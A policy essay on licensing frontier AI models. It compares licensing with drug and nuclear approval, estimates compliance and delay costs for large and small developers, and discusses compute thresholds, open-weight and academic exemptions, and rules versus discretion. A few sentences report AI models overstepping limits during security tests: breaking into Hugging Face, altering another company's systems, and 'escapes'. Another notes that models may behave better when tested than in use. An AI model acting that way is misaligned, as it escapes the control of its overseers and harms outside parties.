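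Politicians have recently tried to speed up the process. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lowered hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors, and an executive order in May 2025 called for decisions within 18 months. In March 2026 the NRC allowed TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, to build a new type of reactor in Wyoming, about two years after it applied. TerraPower has rich investors and a lot of federal money, so its success is weak evidence of how a company with Larkspur's budget would fare.

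### What approval has bought

The best-known success of premarket review was keeping thalidomide off the American market. The drug went on sale in many countries in the late 1950s and harmed more than 10,000 babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, blocked it in the early 1960s by repeatedly asking its distributor for better evidence of safety. She acted under the 1938 law, so the case supports reviewing drugs for safety before sale, but it doesn't show that the benefits of the stricter 1962 law outweighed its drawbacks.

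The 1962 law did remove many ineffective medicines. When the FDA applied the new standard to about 3,400 products it had approved under the old one, it judged roughly 1,050 ineffective. This seems to contradict Peltzman, whose sources classed fewer than 10 percent of new drugs as ineffective. The difference may arise because the FDA counted products, many of them combinations of older drugs, while Peltzman counted new chemicals.

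Approval also produces trust, which is harder to measure. A doctor can prescribe a drug from a company she has never heard of because she knows the FDA has examined the drug's trials. Approval thus remedies Akerlof's problem of buyers who can't judge quality. Some of the harms of approval are just as hard to see. If approval is slow, some patients die while they wait for a good drug, and delays to nuclear power have meant more pollution from coal.

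### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's veto. The veto gives companies a reason to test carefully and to behave well afterward, because they will want approval for their next product. Both incentives should work on AI developers, whose income depends on a steady supply of new models.

The FDA also depends on knowing who is developing drugs and when they run a trial. A frontier AI regulator could identify developers and training runs fairly easily, since only a few companies train the largest models and the biggest training runs are hard to hide. That could change if training gets cheaper or developers move to countries that don't require a license.

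It is less clear what an AI authority would approve. A molecule stays the same after approval, but users can change what a model can do by fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software. An unapproved drug can be stored without hurting anyone, but thieves could use an unapproved model, so Carpenter and Ezell also consider requiring approval before training.

The greatest difference is that drug trials can count how often most harms occur, while no trial can do this for AI catastrophes. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one person it harms. Testers can attack an AI model thousands of times, but they will mostly try things they have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before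 2008, which didn't include a bad enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

Nuclear regulators deal with rare disasters too, and they estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody can yet divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates. An AI license might therefore impose costs like those of a drug trial while providing much weaker evidence of safety. Testing would still be useful, because it can reveal that a model helps people make a known pathogen.

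Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could learn what to test for through lighter rules, such as reporting requirements, much as drug regulation developed over most of a century. They acknowledge that the first disaster could be too severe to learn from.

They also suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few companies, because officials can keep track of them and the companies can afford to comply. If so, AI licensing would be easier to administer in the concentrated market that its critics fear. The drug industry is a partial counterexample, since the FDA oversees well over a thousand small companies. But the FDA has had decades to learn how, and those companies have patents to protect them and large buyers for their discoveries.

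## Would a license add much to the barriers of compute and capital?

A license would probably add little to the barriers facing companies that want to match the best AI models, because the computing already costs more than almost anyone can pay. It could matter much more to companies a few months behind the leaders. They spend far less, and a license requirement written for today's largest models could apply to theirs within a year or two.

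### The case that a license excludes nobody new

Supporters of licensing argue that if only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models, a license required only for those models won't keep out anyone whom the cost of training doesn't already keep out.

*Certified Safe* makes this argument for a licensing system modeled on the FAA's certification of aircraft. A developer would need permission before starting any training run above a large compute threshold, such as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on safety requirements and on experiments to show that the model meets them. The developer could release the model only if the results satisfied the regulator.

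The paper rates each problem with its plan by how hard it would be to solve, and rates the burden on small companies as "shallow." It argues that few small companies would ever apply for a license, because one training run might cost $1 billion by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032. Companies that did reach the frontier would have rich backers, as Elon Musk's xAI does; investors valued it at $24 billion in May 2024.

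*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) extends the argument to companies that fine-tune existing models. It considers rules for those that use more than 15 percent of the original training compute. It gives the cost of training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as about $100 million, so that much fine-tuning would cost over $15 million. According to the paper, only large organizations could sustain this. Larkspur, with $20 million, could barely afford to do it once.

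The argument rests on the sound principle that a license reduces competition only if it stops a company that would otherwise have entered. If a frontier model costs $500 million, Larkspur won't build one whatever the law requires.

### What the frontier costs in 2026

Recent figures support the claim that few companies can afford to train frontier models. According to estimates by the research group Epoch AI, charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run by July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027, so the forecast in *Certified Safe* looks about right.

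Developers also spend a lot on experiments before the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs for models it released.

Serving customers takes still more computing. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A data center that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion to build. In June, Epoch AI expected capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. A $10 million license application would add very little to these sums.

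The leading developers haven't monopolized the world's computing power, though. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. A newcomer with enough money can therefore rent chips, but it may have to rent them from a competitor. Three companies control roughly two thirds of the world's cloud computing, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026).

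Brookings also cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, account for about 80 percent of usage and 96 percent of revenue. The revenue figure probably exaggerates their dominance, because people who run an open-weight model on their own machines may pay its developer nothing. Still, a company that has built its software around one model may find it expensive to switch, which gives established developers an advantage largely unrelated to their access to chips.

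*Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, predicted that control of computing and data would protect the leading developers for longer than patents and secrecy would, and that newcomers would end up building applications on the leaders' models. The paper also lists expertise in AI safety and governance among the advantages that grow with early success. A licensing law would make that expertise more valuable, because developers would need it to win approval. Even a cheap license could therefore strengthen an existing barrier.

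### What compliance might cost

Most published estimates concern lighter rules than a license. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the strictest duties that EU negotiators were then considering for general-purpose models, including extra internal and external testing, documentation, and a quality management system. The total was about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and €1.4 million for one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>. The investment needed to build the model rises from €61 million to €2 billion, so compliance costs fall from 1.34 percent of the investment to 0.07 percent.

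The Future Society called these costs negligible and argued for stricter rules, but in its figures they are almost entirely fixed, since they less than double while the investment grows 33-fold. The figures also understate the burden on a small developer. About €41 million of the €61 million investment in the smallest model is staff costs, which The Future Society based on half of OpenAI's staff spending in 2022, and a startup would have a much smaller payroll. If we exclude staff costs entirely, compliance comes to about 4 percent of the investment in that model.

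Estimates for American rules are also fairly low. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used several language models to estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with a New York bill as it then stood. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to about $560,000.

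Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, did the same for the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule for developers of advanced models. The department expected the rule to require 5,000 hours of work a year in total from up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. Industry groups called this far too low, and the language models' first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Guesses by 2025 language models are weak evidence, but official estimates can also be badly wrong. Rinehart cites a government review of paperwork estimates that found one was as much as $270 million too low and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

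*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher estimate for compliance with the EU's AI Act, up to 17 percent of the cost of an AI system. That estimate dates from 2021 and doesn't concern frontier models. Most AI systems cost far less to build than frontier models, so a fixed compliance cost is a larger share of their total cost.

A license would probably cost more than these rules because the developer would have to convince a regulator, not just file reports. The $24 million average for Class II medical devices gives some idea of how much more.

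### The same rule for two developers

Suppose Brightwater spends $1 billion on a model and Larkspur spends $10 million, and each expects sales of twice what it spends. A license costs each company $1.5 million in compliance, roughly The Future Society's highest figure, and delays each release by 90 days. As before, Brightwater's investors want a return of 10 percent a year and Larkspur's want 25 percent. Brightwater's staff can work on other products during the wait, but Larkspur's forty employees, who each cost $200,000 a year, can't.

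| | Brightwater | Larkspur |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without a licensing law | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Compliance bill | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Salaries during the wait | None | $2 million |
| Loss from receiving the sales revenue 90 days late | $46 million | $1.1 million |
| Profit with a license | $952 million | $5.4 million |

Brightwater loses about 5 percent of its profit and Larkspur loses 46 percent. Delay accounts for more of each loss than compliance does, so a regulator that wanted to help Larkspur might do better to decide quickly than to waive its fees.

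Delay costs even more if the companies lose sales instead of postponing them. Suppose a foreign developer that needs no license releases a better model a year after the planned launch date, and nobody buys the older models after that. The wait then costs each company about a quarter of its sales. Brightwater's profit falls to about $505 million and Larkspur's to $1.6 million, before allowing for interest. A one-in-ten chance of refusal would wipe out nearly all of Larkspur's remaining expected profit, while Brightwater could still expect to make about $350 million.

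This matters only if Larkspur needs a license. A $10 million model would be well below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so supporters of licensing can fairly reply that their law would not apply to a company like Larkspur.

### More models above the threshold

A threshold fixed in FLOP covers more models each year because developers keep training larger ones. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold equal to today's largest training run would be a tenth of the largest run about 17 months from now.

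*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models such thresholds would cover. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and two had used more than 10<sup>26</sup>. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold and 45 to 148 above the higher one. They expect a threshold always set at a tenth of the largest training run to cover about 14 to 16 new models a year.

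These forecasts extrapolate from models released between 2017 and 2023. They also count models, and one company can release several, so the number of companies needing a license would grow more slowly than the number of models. Still, the forecasts suggest that a fixed threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could eventually affect more than a handful of developers.

A threshold that the regulator lowers as algorithms improve would be a bigger threat to Larkspur. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that matching the abilities of a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which cost more than $150 million in 2024, will cost $1 million by 2028. Better algorithms account for most of the drop, so the cheaper model would use less compute and wouldn't need a license unless the regulator lowered the threshold. A run that used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would still cost nearly $40 million in 2028 if chips kept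 doubling their performance per dollar every two years, as the paper assumes.

The regulator would then have to choose between raising the threshold to keep the number of applications manageable and lowering it to catch cheap models with dangerous abilities. *Certified Safe* counts this dilemma among its "deep" problems. The EU's threshold is already low enough to reach for tens of millions, according to the European Commission.

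### Competing from a few months behind

A company can compete with the leaders without matching them. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at cyber tasks and about as good at them as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. Many customers would accept a model that far behind if it were cheap enough.

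Companies in this position have spent much less than the leaders. Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development over a recent year, and Z.ai spent $216 million, not counting hardware it owned. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024.

Followers may be able to save money by copying. They can learn from the leaders' published research or train on the answers of a leader's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If copying lets a company skip experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of its research computing. As expected, the share was higher at MiniMax, about 23 percent, than at OpenAI, 10 percent, but it was only 12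 percent at Z.ai. Denain and Wu rightly consider three companies too few to settle the matter.

The Chinese startup DeepSeek is the best-known low-cost entrant. It reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, used about $5.6 million of chip time. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, though people often quote it as the price of the model. If final runs took the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as they did at the other three companies, that computing cost roughly $25 million to $58 million in total. Many startups that could never afford a $500 million training run could still raise that much.

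The defense of licensing doesn't account for companies like MiniMax. A $10 million application would equal about 7 percent of what MiniMax spends on research computing each year, which is noticeable but not prohibitive. Waiting for a decision could do more damage. If the regulator decided the leaders' applications 90 days faster, much as the FDA tends to favor large drug companies, a follower six months behind would fall nine months behind.

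*Certified Safe* also treats delay as a serious problem, because no AI developer's lead lasts longer than a year. It expresses hope that reviews would speed up with experience, as they have at the FDA, where the median review of a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But even 11 months is longer than GLM-5.3's lag behind the closed models.

### A barrier that money can't remove

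An investor who believes in Larkspur can give it money for chips, and computing power gets cheaper every year without a change in the law. But an investor can't overturn a regulator's refusal to grant a license, and Larkspur can't buy the record of approved models that makes a regulator trust Brightwater.

A license can also make it harder to raise the capital, because investors risk funding a model that the regulator then refuses. If the regulator refuses one finished model in ten, the expected loss from refusal on a new company's $500 million training run is $50 million, five times the cost of a $10 million application. Comparing only the application cost with the training budget therefore understates what a license adds.

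### Startups under China's approval system

China has had something close to a license since 2023, and startups have grown there anyway. Companies must register generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) says officials began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values." Loesel opposes government review of American models before release, but he worries mainly about political control rather than barriers to entry.

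DeepSeek and Moonshot, two startups founded in 2023, now make some of the world's best open-weight models. China's internet regulator said it had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. A license evidently doesn't have to stop startups from entering the market, even when its criteria are vague and political.

But unlike the main American proposals, the Chinese rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, not to training a model or selling it abroad. DeepSeek could build and test its models before it needed approval, and MiniMax earns most of its revenue in other countries. A startup would have much less freedom if it needed permission to train a model.

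Chinese startups also face less foreign competition at home, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. The Chinese government wants a strong domestic AI industry, which gives officials a reason to approve promising companies. An American regulator that preferred to oversee only a few developers might be less willing to license new ones.

The success of a few startups doesn't show how many others gave up. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. The approval system could be partly responsible, but so could American restrictions on chip exports and fierce price competition in China. DeepSeek had money from the hedge fund High-Flyer, so it could wait for approval without revenue from customers for much longer than Larkspur could.

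## Can open-source and academic projects be exempted?

Legislators could exempt most open-source and academic projects from a license without much danger, because few of them train models near the frontier. An open-weight model that is almost as capable as the best closed ones is harder to exempt, because nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous.

### Four ways to draw the line

A law can exempt a developer because its model took little computation to train, because the developer is small, because the work is research, or because the developer publishes the model's weights. The existing laws that make these distinctions don't require a license, but a licensing law would need similar ones.

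The EU's AI Act relies mainly on compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Commission can also include equally capable models that used less compute, and it must update the threshold when the technology makes that necessary. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but the Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that the heavier duties apply until the Commission agrees.

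California's SB 53 sets thresholds for both compute and revenue. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP must publish a short report on each new model, covering things like its languages and intended uses, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, and Illinois's law closely follows the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

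| Law or proposal | Training compute | Developer's size | Main duties above the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | No size test | Risk assessment, testing, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California, New York and Illinois | Over 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Over $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework and risk assessments, plus a yearly outside audit in Illinois from 2028 |
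| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | Over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Testing, independent evaluation, security, and a government power to block release |

Anthropic's June proposal would cover a developer only if it exceeded both the compute threshold and one of the size thresholds. Larkspur could train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and still be exempt because it is below the size thresholds. Sacks's complaint about the low compute threshold is therefore much weaker against this proposal than it would be against a bill that used the compute threshold alone.

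### Exempting research

The AI Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research and development, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* also leaves out models that a developer uses for research or prototyping before putting them on the market.

Large companies also do research, so they benefit from these exclusions. The exclusions arguably cover tests of an unreleased frontier model, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during such a test. An exemption meant for academics could therefore also cover some of the most dangerous research.

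New York exempts particular institutions instead. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they do academic research on AI. It also excludes Empire AI, a research computing consortium. An earlier version of the bill exempted colleges anywhere. Under the final text, a Boston university that lets New Yorkers use its frontier model is not exempt, and neither is an independent nonprofit lab.

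California's law has no exemption for colleges, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Its revenue test counts all of a developer's revenue, not just income from AI. A large private university takes in billions of dollars a year, so if one of its labs trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the university would face the same duties as OpenAI. Anthropic's proposal largely avoids this by counting only AI revenue. For now the problem is mostly theoretical, because a training run that large costs far more than almost any academic lab can spend.

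Most academics who study frontier models study models they didn't train. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* helps them because its definition of deployment excludes sharing a model mainly for research, so a developer can give a university early access without first publishing a report. This probably does more for academic research today than an exemption for universities that train frontier models, since hardly any do.

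### Three developers under two laws

According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the AI Act also exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source license from preparing technical documentation for officials or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk.

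Three imaginary developers illustrate how these rules work together. A university lab trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and publishes the weights. Larkspur takes an open-weight model that someone else trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 10<sup>24</sup>. Fenwick, a company with rich investors, trains its own model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and gives the weights away. It spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research but has $200 million in revenue.

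| | EU AI Act | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| University lab | Copyright policy and training data summary, or nothing if the model is only for research | Nothing |
| Larkspur | No duties as the maker of a new model | Probably nothing |
| Fenwick | Every duty for models with systemic risk | Short report on each model, and incident reports |

Both laws impose little burden on the university or Larkspur. In the Commission's view, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes responsible for it as a new model only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in this example, that much compute would cost more than $60 million at 2025 prices, or three times what Larkspur has raised.

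New York's wording leaves a little more doubt. The original training counts toward whether a model is a frontier model, so Larkspur's version is one. But the duties fall on a person who has used the threshold amount of computing power to train the model, and Larkspur hasn't. If a court disagreed, Larkspur would have to file only the short report and incident reports.

The laws differ most over Fenwick. Its revenue is low because it gives its main product away, so New York gives it light duties even though anyone in the world can download that product. New York's earlier bill would probably have treated Fenwick as a large developer, since its threshold was based on spending $100 million on training compute rather than on revenue. Anthropic's proposal would also cover Fenwick because of how much Fenwick spends on research. If legislators want to exempt small developers without exempting large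 open-weight ones, spending is a better test than revenue.

### Models that nobody can recall

An open-weight model can do whatever an equally capable closed model can, and its developer has fewer ways to limit the damage. If Brightwater learns that criminals are using its closed model to attack hospitals, it can close their accounts and add safeguards. If Fenwick learns the same about its open-weight model, it can publish a safer version, but the criminals can keep the old one and fine-tune away any safeguards it had. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Amodei has made this argument. Even the July letter supporting open weights, which Microsoft (2026) published, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them.

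It is therefore hard to justify exempting a highly capable model just because it is open. The EU does not exempt such models, but according to Tech Brew, the White House's voluntary review of new models' cyber abilities covers only closed ones.

An article in Tech Policy Press objects to exempting models with published weights from the White House review, using Meta's Muse Spark as an example. During a security test, a contractor's mistake gave version 1.1, a closed model, access to the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would exempt it from the review without making it behave any better.

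The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* replies that several recent escapes involved closed models, and that closed developers control their models' safeguards and hosting. Both points are true, but the second counts against the exemption. A closed developer can still fix a problem after release, so a review before release matters more for an open model.

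A licensing authority could also make the opposite mistake and ban open weights without intending to. It would do so if it required developers to monitor every user, to withdraw a model within a day, or to update the safeguards on every copy. It could avoid this by applying such requirements only to copies the developer controls and relying on pre-release tests for the rest.

In 2024, NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to set criteria for which models need testing before developers publish the weights. Third Way, a think tank, would require a review of any lab's frontier model before release. It would define frontier models by capability as well as training compute.

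The tests would have to be harder for open models. Suppose Brightwater's and Fenwick's models both contain enough information to help someone design a pathogen, but refuse to do so. Brightwater might reasonably pass, because it can keep the refusals in place and watch for people trying to get around them. Fenwick should fail, because users can remove the refusals cheaply. But if Fenwick had left the dangerous material out of the training data, and testers with a realistic budget couldn't restore it by fine-tuning, there would be much less reason to deny Fenwick a license.

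This is fair to open-weight developers, because the authority would judge both companies by what users could do with their models. It could still make open releases rare. As models get better at biology and hacking, more of them will have abilities that developers can't remove without making the models less useful.

Fenwick might answer that a Chinese developer has already published an equally dangerous model, so refusing Fenwick a license would protect nobody. This is a serious argument, because the refusal would remove a competitor while adding very little safety. But if authorities always accepted it, developers could use each dangerous release to justify the next. California, New York and Illinois take a middle position. When defining catastrophic risk, they disregard information that is publicly available elsewhere, unless the only other source is another general-purpose AI model.

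### Staying below the threshold

Any threshold gives developers a reason to stop just below it. Suppose a license costs $10 million a year and applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company with $490 million makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. Growing to $510 million would add $4 million of profit but cost $10 million, so the company is better off staying where it is unless it can grow past $540 million. An exemption meant to help small developers could discourage one from becoming a serious rival to Brightwater. Duties that increase in several small steps would do less harm.

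Another problem with compute thresholds is deciding which computation to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should include the computation it uses to generate artificial training data or to run failed training experiments. It is also unclear how to count computation for a model that keeps learning after release. Two states with the same threshold could use different counting methods, and a developer near the threshold would choose whichever method gave the lower figure.

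Developers can also stay below the threshold by training a smaller model to imitate a frontier model. New York's earlier bill covered such models, but according to MultiState, the final law leaves them out. This helps startups, which often can't afford to train a model any other way, but it also means that a capable copy can be exempt from the duties that apply to the original.

Training compute has also become a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, improved on earlier models largely by using more computation on each answer. A few months later, the much smaller o3-mini matched o1 at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that o3-mini's training reached 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

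Caputo argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that nearly every frontier AI law assumes new abilities come mainly from larger pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Caputo thought developers might be running out of text. Training runs have kept growing, so a shortage hasn't stopped the leading developers, but the point that new abilities can come from other sources still holds. The state laws partly address this by counting the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, but they don't count the computation a model uses to answer questions.

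Legislators could instead require a license for any model with specified dangerous abilities. Those abilities would be a better measure of risk, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the requirement would give developers a reason not to look for them.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating frontier AI companies instead of particular models. Their sample law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development toward advanced general-purpose AI. Officials can track a company's spending more easily than its training methods, and the list of companies that spend this much changes slowly. The regulator wouldn't have to decide whether an updated model is a new one. It could also look at risks that don't come from any single model, such as a spy on the staff or a poorly guarded research secret.

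This approach would answer most of the objection that licensing costs too much. A $10 million application is at most 1 percent of a year's research spending for any company above the threshold, and Larkspur would never have to apply. The threshold would give companies a reason to divide their spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. An attempt to hide the spending would probably be obvious, because so few companies spend $1 billion on AI research.

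Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous models may come from companies below the threshold. If models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, regulating only the biggest spenders wouldn't be enough.

That situation may not be far off. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 is only months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, yet the company may well spend less than $1 billion a year on research, judging by its disclosures when it went public. Anthropic's proposal has the same gap if Z.ai's AI revenue is also below $500 million.

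In SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law. SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year. A licensing law could go further by exempting small companies in general but letting the authority designate a particular model for regulation, as the European Commission can. Larkspur would then be exempt only as long as its model wasn't especially dangerous, which is sensible for safety but gives its investors less certainty.

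### A safe harbor for open weights

A safe harbor protects companies from legal liability if they meet stated conditions. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposed one to increase the supply of open-weight models. The leading developers would get the antitrust protection they want for work on safety and on preventing the theft of their models. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had checked each one for risks.

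The proposal concerns antitrust law and wouldn't exempt anyone from a license. It would still help Larkspur, which could plan its products around a steady supply of models to fine-tune. Many companies could host the same model, and competition among them would push the price toward the cost of computing. Larkspur would depend on the leaders for future models, but they couldn't take away the weights it already had, whereas they could cut off its access to a closed model it rented.

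The schedule is the weak point, because a developer that had promised a release by March would want the evaluators to finish by March, and officials might be reluctant to cancel a deal that was lowering prices. Unless the evaluators could reject a model without putting the developer's antitrust protection at risk, everyone involved would have a reason to approve a doubtful one.

A licensing law could include a narrower safe harbor that keeps open-weight releases lawful but still requires testing. If Fenwick's model passed a stated set of tests, including attempts to restore dangerous abilities by fine-tuning, the authority would not penalize Fenwick for failing to control other people's copies. Fenwick would still be responsible if it had lied about the results.

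### Lighter licenses for research

Nuclear law offers a model for academic projects. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a license for research reactors, many of which belong to universities, but limits their regulation to the minimum needed for safety and security. The regulator must also leave room for widespread and varied research. It can therefore accept a simpler application from a university than from a power company.

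An AI authority could similarly offer universities a quick, cheap license to train and study a powerful model, on condition that they keep the weights secure. A university that later wanted to publish the weights or sell access would have to pass the full tests. This is safer than exempting research altogether, because the authority would know about the model and could require basic precautions.

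Research reactors, however, can safely have lighter rules partly because they are small. The one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produces up to 6 megawatts of heat, while a large power reactor produces about 3,000. A university's AI model, by contrast, could be just as capable as a commercial one, and if someone stole the weights, the university's intention to use them for research would make no difference.

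Security is therefore the most important condition, and it may be the hardest for a university to meet. Campuses have open networks and a constant flow of students and visitors. Many universities could share the cost of a secure computing center, where researchers could run experiments without removing the weights. Academics could study commercial models there too, but only if the developers agreed or the law required them to provide access. Without such a law, Brightwater could decide which academics got to look for flaws in its models.

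## Should licenses be granted by fixed rules or by official judgment?

For developers that aren't exempt, getting a license would depend on how much freedom officials have to refuse one. Fixed rules work best for dangers that testers can measure, such as a model's skill at hacking. For now, officials will have to use judgment about other dangers, which is risky unless they must give reasons that a court can check. In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models offline without publishing any criteria, which made a leading developer, rather than a startup, the first company hurt by official judgment.

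### What each kind of license would mean for Larkspur

Under fixed rules, the authority has to approve everyone who meets conditions stated in advance. Driver's licensing comes close, since an examiner who thinks the roads are too crowded still can't fail a good driver. The alternative is discretion, which lets officials decide each case by judgment. The Civil Aeronautics Board had a great deal of discretion in deciding what "public convenience and necessity" required.

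Suppose a rule says that a model gets a license if it fails at least 95 of 100 specified hacking tasks. Larkspur can test its model on the tasks before applying and retrain it if it completes more than five. If the authority refuses the license anyway, a judge only has to count the results. If the law instead says that a model must be "safe enough," Larkspur may not learn what that means until it gets the decision.

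This uncertainty could stop Larkspur from building the model. In the earlier example, Larkspur could bear the application cost and a year's wait, but not a one-in-five chance of refusal as well. It would go ahead if it knew the authority had to approve any model that passed the tests.

But a model could fail all 100 tasks and still be very good at a kind of attack that nobody had thought of when officials wrote the tasks, and the authority would have to approve it. Brightwater could also persuade the authority to require the training method Brightwater already uses. It would have to succeed only once, and from then on Larkspur couldn't get a license for a model trained with a safer method.

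An official with discretion could refuse the dangerous model and accept Larkspur's safer method. But companies would then have a reason to lobby over every decision. Brightwater can hire lawyers who used to work for the authority, and its chief executive can probably get a meeting with the person in charge. Officials can also reward their political friends. Fixed rules make this harder to hide, because anyone can compare a decision with the list of tests.

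### The case for starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a set procedure for testing dangerous abilities. It recommends starting mostly with principles, while regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers apply them. Governments would urgently build their own expertise, and the requirements would probably become more specific over time.

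They argue that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, many safety practices are new, and regulators know less than developers do. A regulator may therefore be unable to write a good detailed rule but still be able to tell whether a company's precautions are adequate, much as an editor can recognize a weak article without being able to list everything that makes a good one. Developers are the most likely to invent better precautions, but their interests differ from the public's, so someone else has to check their work.

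Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind this advice and accept that anyone who disputes them might prefer more rules. One is that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. That is reasonable for Brightwater, but not for Larkspur if models like Larkspur's also need a license. None of the seven assumptions is about whether officials will treat companies impartially. A vague principle also gives officials far more power if they can use it to refuse a license than if they can only use it to ask for better precautions.

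Officials may be able to write fixed rules for some dangers sooner than for others. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that hacking is a good candidate, because a model either exploits a real flaw in a program or doesn't. It is much harder to agree on a test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Even a hacking test involves some judgment, since a model's score depends on the time and tools that testers give it, but officials could set both in advance.

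### An order that disclaimed licensing

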